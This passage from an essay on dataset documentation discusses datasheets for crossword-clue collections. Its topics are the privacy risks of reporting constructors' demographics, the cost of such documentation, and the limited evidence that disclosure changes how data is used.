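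Guessing people's demographics from their names can misclassify them, and it takes away their choice about what to disclose. When people haven't described themselves, McMillan-Major and Bender suggest using studies of a larger population, such as surveys of Wikipedia's editors. This is less useful for crosswords because the available figures on constructors cover little besides gender. A survey of all constructors could also be misleading if one newspaper's constructors differ from the rest. In many cases, "unknown" will be the best available answer.

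Even totals can identify people. A table of the 244 constructors whom the *Times* published in 2024, with three categories for gender, five for race and five for age, would have 75 cells with an average of about three people each, and many cells would contain only one person or none. Anyone who knew part of the description of a person alone in a cell could work out the rest. Updating the totals can also reveal someone's race and gender, as when a dataset adds one constructor and its total for Black women rises by one. Publishing separate totals for each trait, and updating them only after several people have joined, would reduce the risk.

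Under these protections, outside researchers see only totals, so they can't compare women's clues with men's. That comparison is one of the most needed to show whether constructors' backgrounds affect content. A newspaper or university could hold the confidential answers, run the comparison and publish the group results. Outsiders would have to trust its work, but the constructors' details would stay private.

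### Whether the work is worth it

Gebru and colleagues admit that datasheets always take time and can expose an organization to legal risk. Bender and Friedman describe a worse outcome in a fictional scenario where their field makes data statements compulsory in 2028. Editors reject papers with missing or inadequate statements without sending them to reviewers, so the number of papers from under-represented regions falls. Other researchers stop creating datasets and reuse old ones, whose statements they can copy. Bender and Friedman meant the scenario as a warning, and proposed mentoring and a looser standard as remedies.

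Some parts of a crossword datasheet take more work to fill in than others. Recording the publisher, date and byline is easy while collecting a puzzle, and Ho wrote a full datasheet in unpaid spare time. Surveying thousands of constructors about their demographics is expensive, and some of them died long ago. A project with little money could start with the printed facts and mark the demographics as unknown.

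A more serious objection is that disclosure may change nothing. Bender and Friedman acknowledged that they couldn't test the benefits of data statements in advance. Datasheets have some experimental support. In a 2021 study, Karen Boyd asked 23 people to think aloud while working with a deliberately problematic dataset, and gave 11 of them a datasheet. Those with the datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often. This suggests that a datasheet can help people notice a problem, but the sample was small, and people who notice a problem may still use the same data.

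People can also ignore what they read. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* reports that companies obtained MegaFace, a collection of face images, although 69% of the images had licenses that prohibited commercial use. The creators of another face dataset, MS-Celeb-1M, withdrew it, but copies and modified versions continued to circulate. Publishing a list of deleted crossword clues would likewise not remove the clues from old copies or from models already trained on them.

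*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organizations require a datasheet before adding a training dataset to their registry. This could help, but if the registry checked only that the datasheet existed, a crossword dataset could pass even if the only information about its writers was the word "found". Requiring a publisher, date and byline for each clue, with "unknown" allowed, would be more useful because researchers could then sort the clues by constructor even if nobody read the datasheet.
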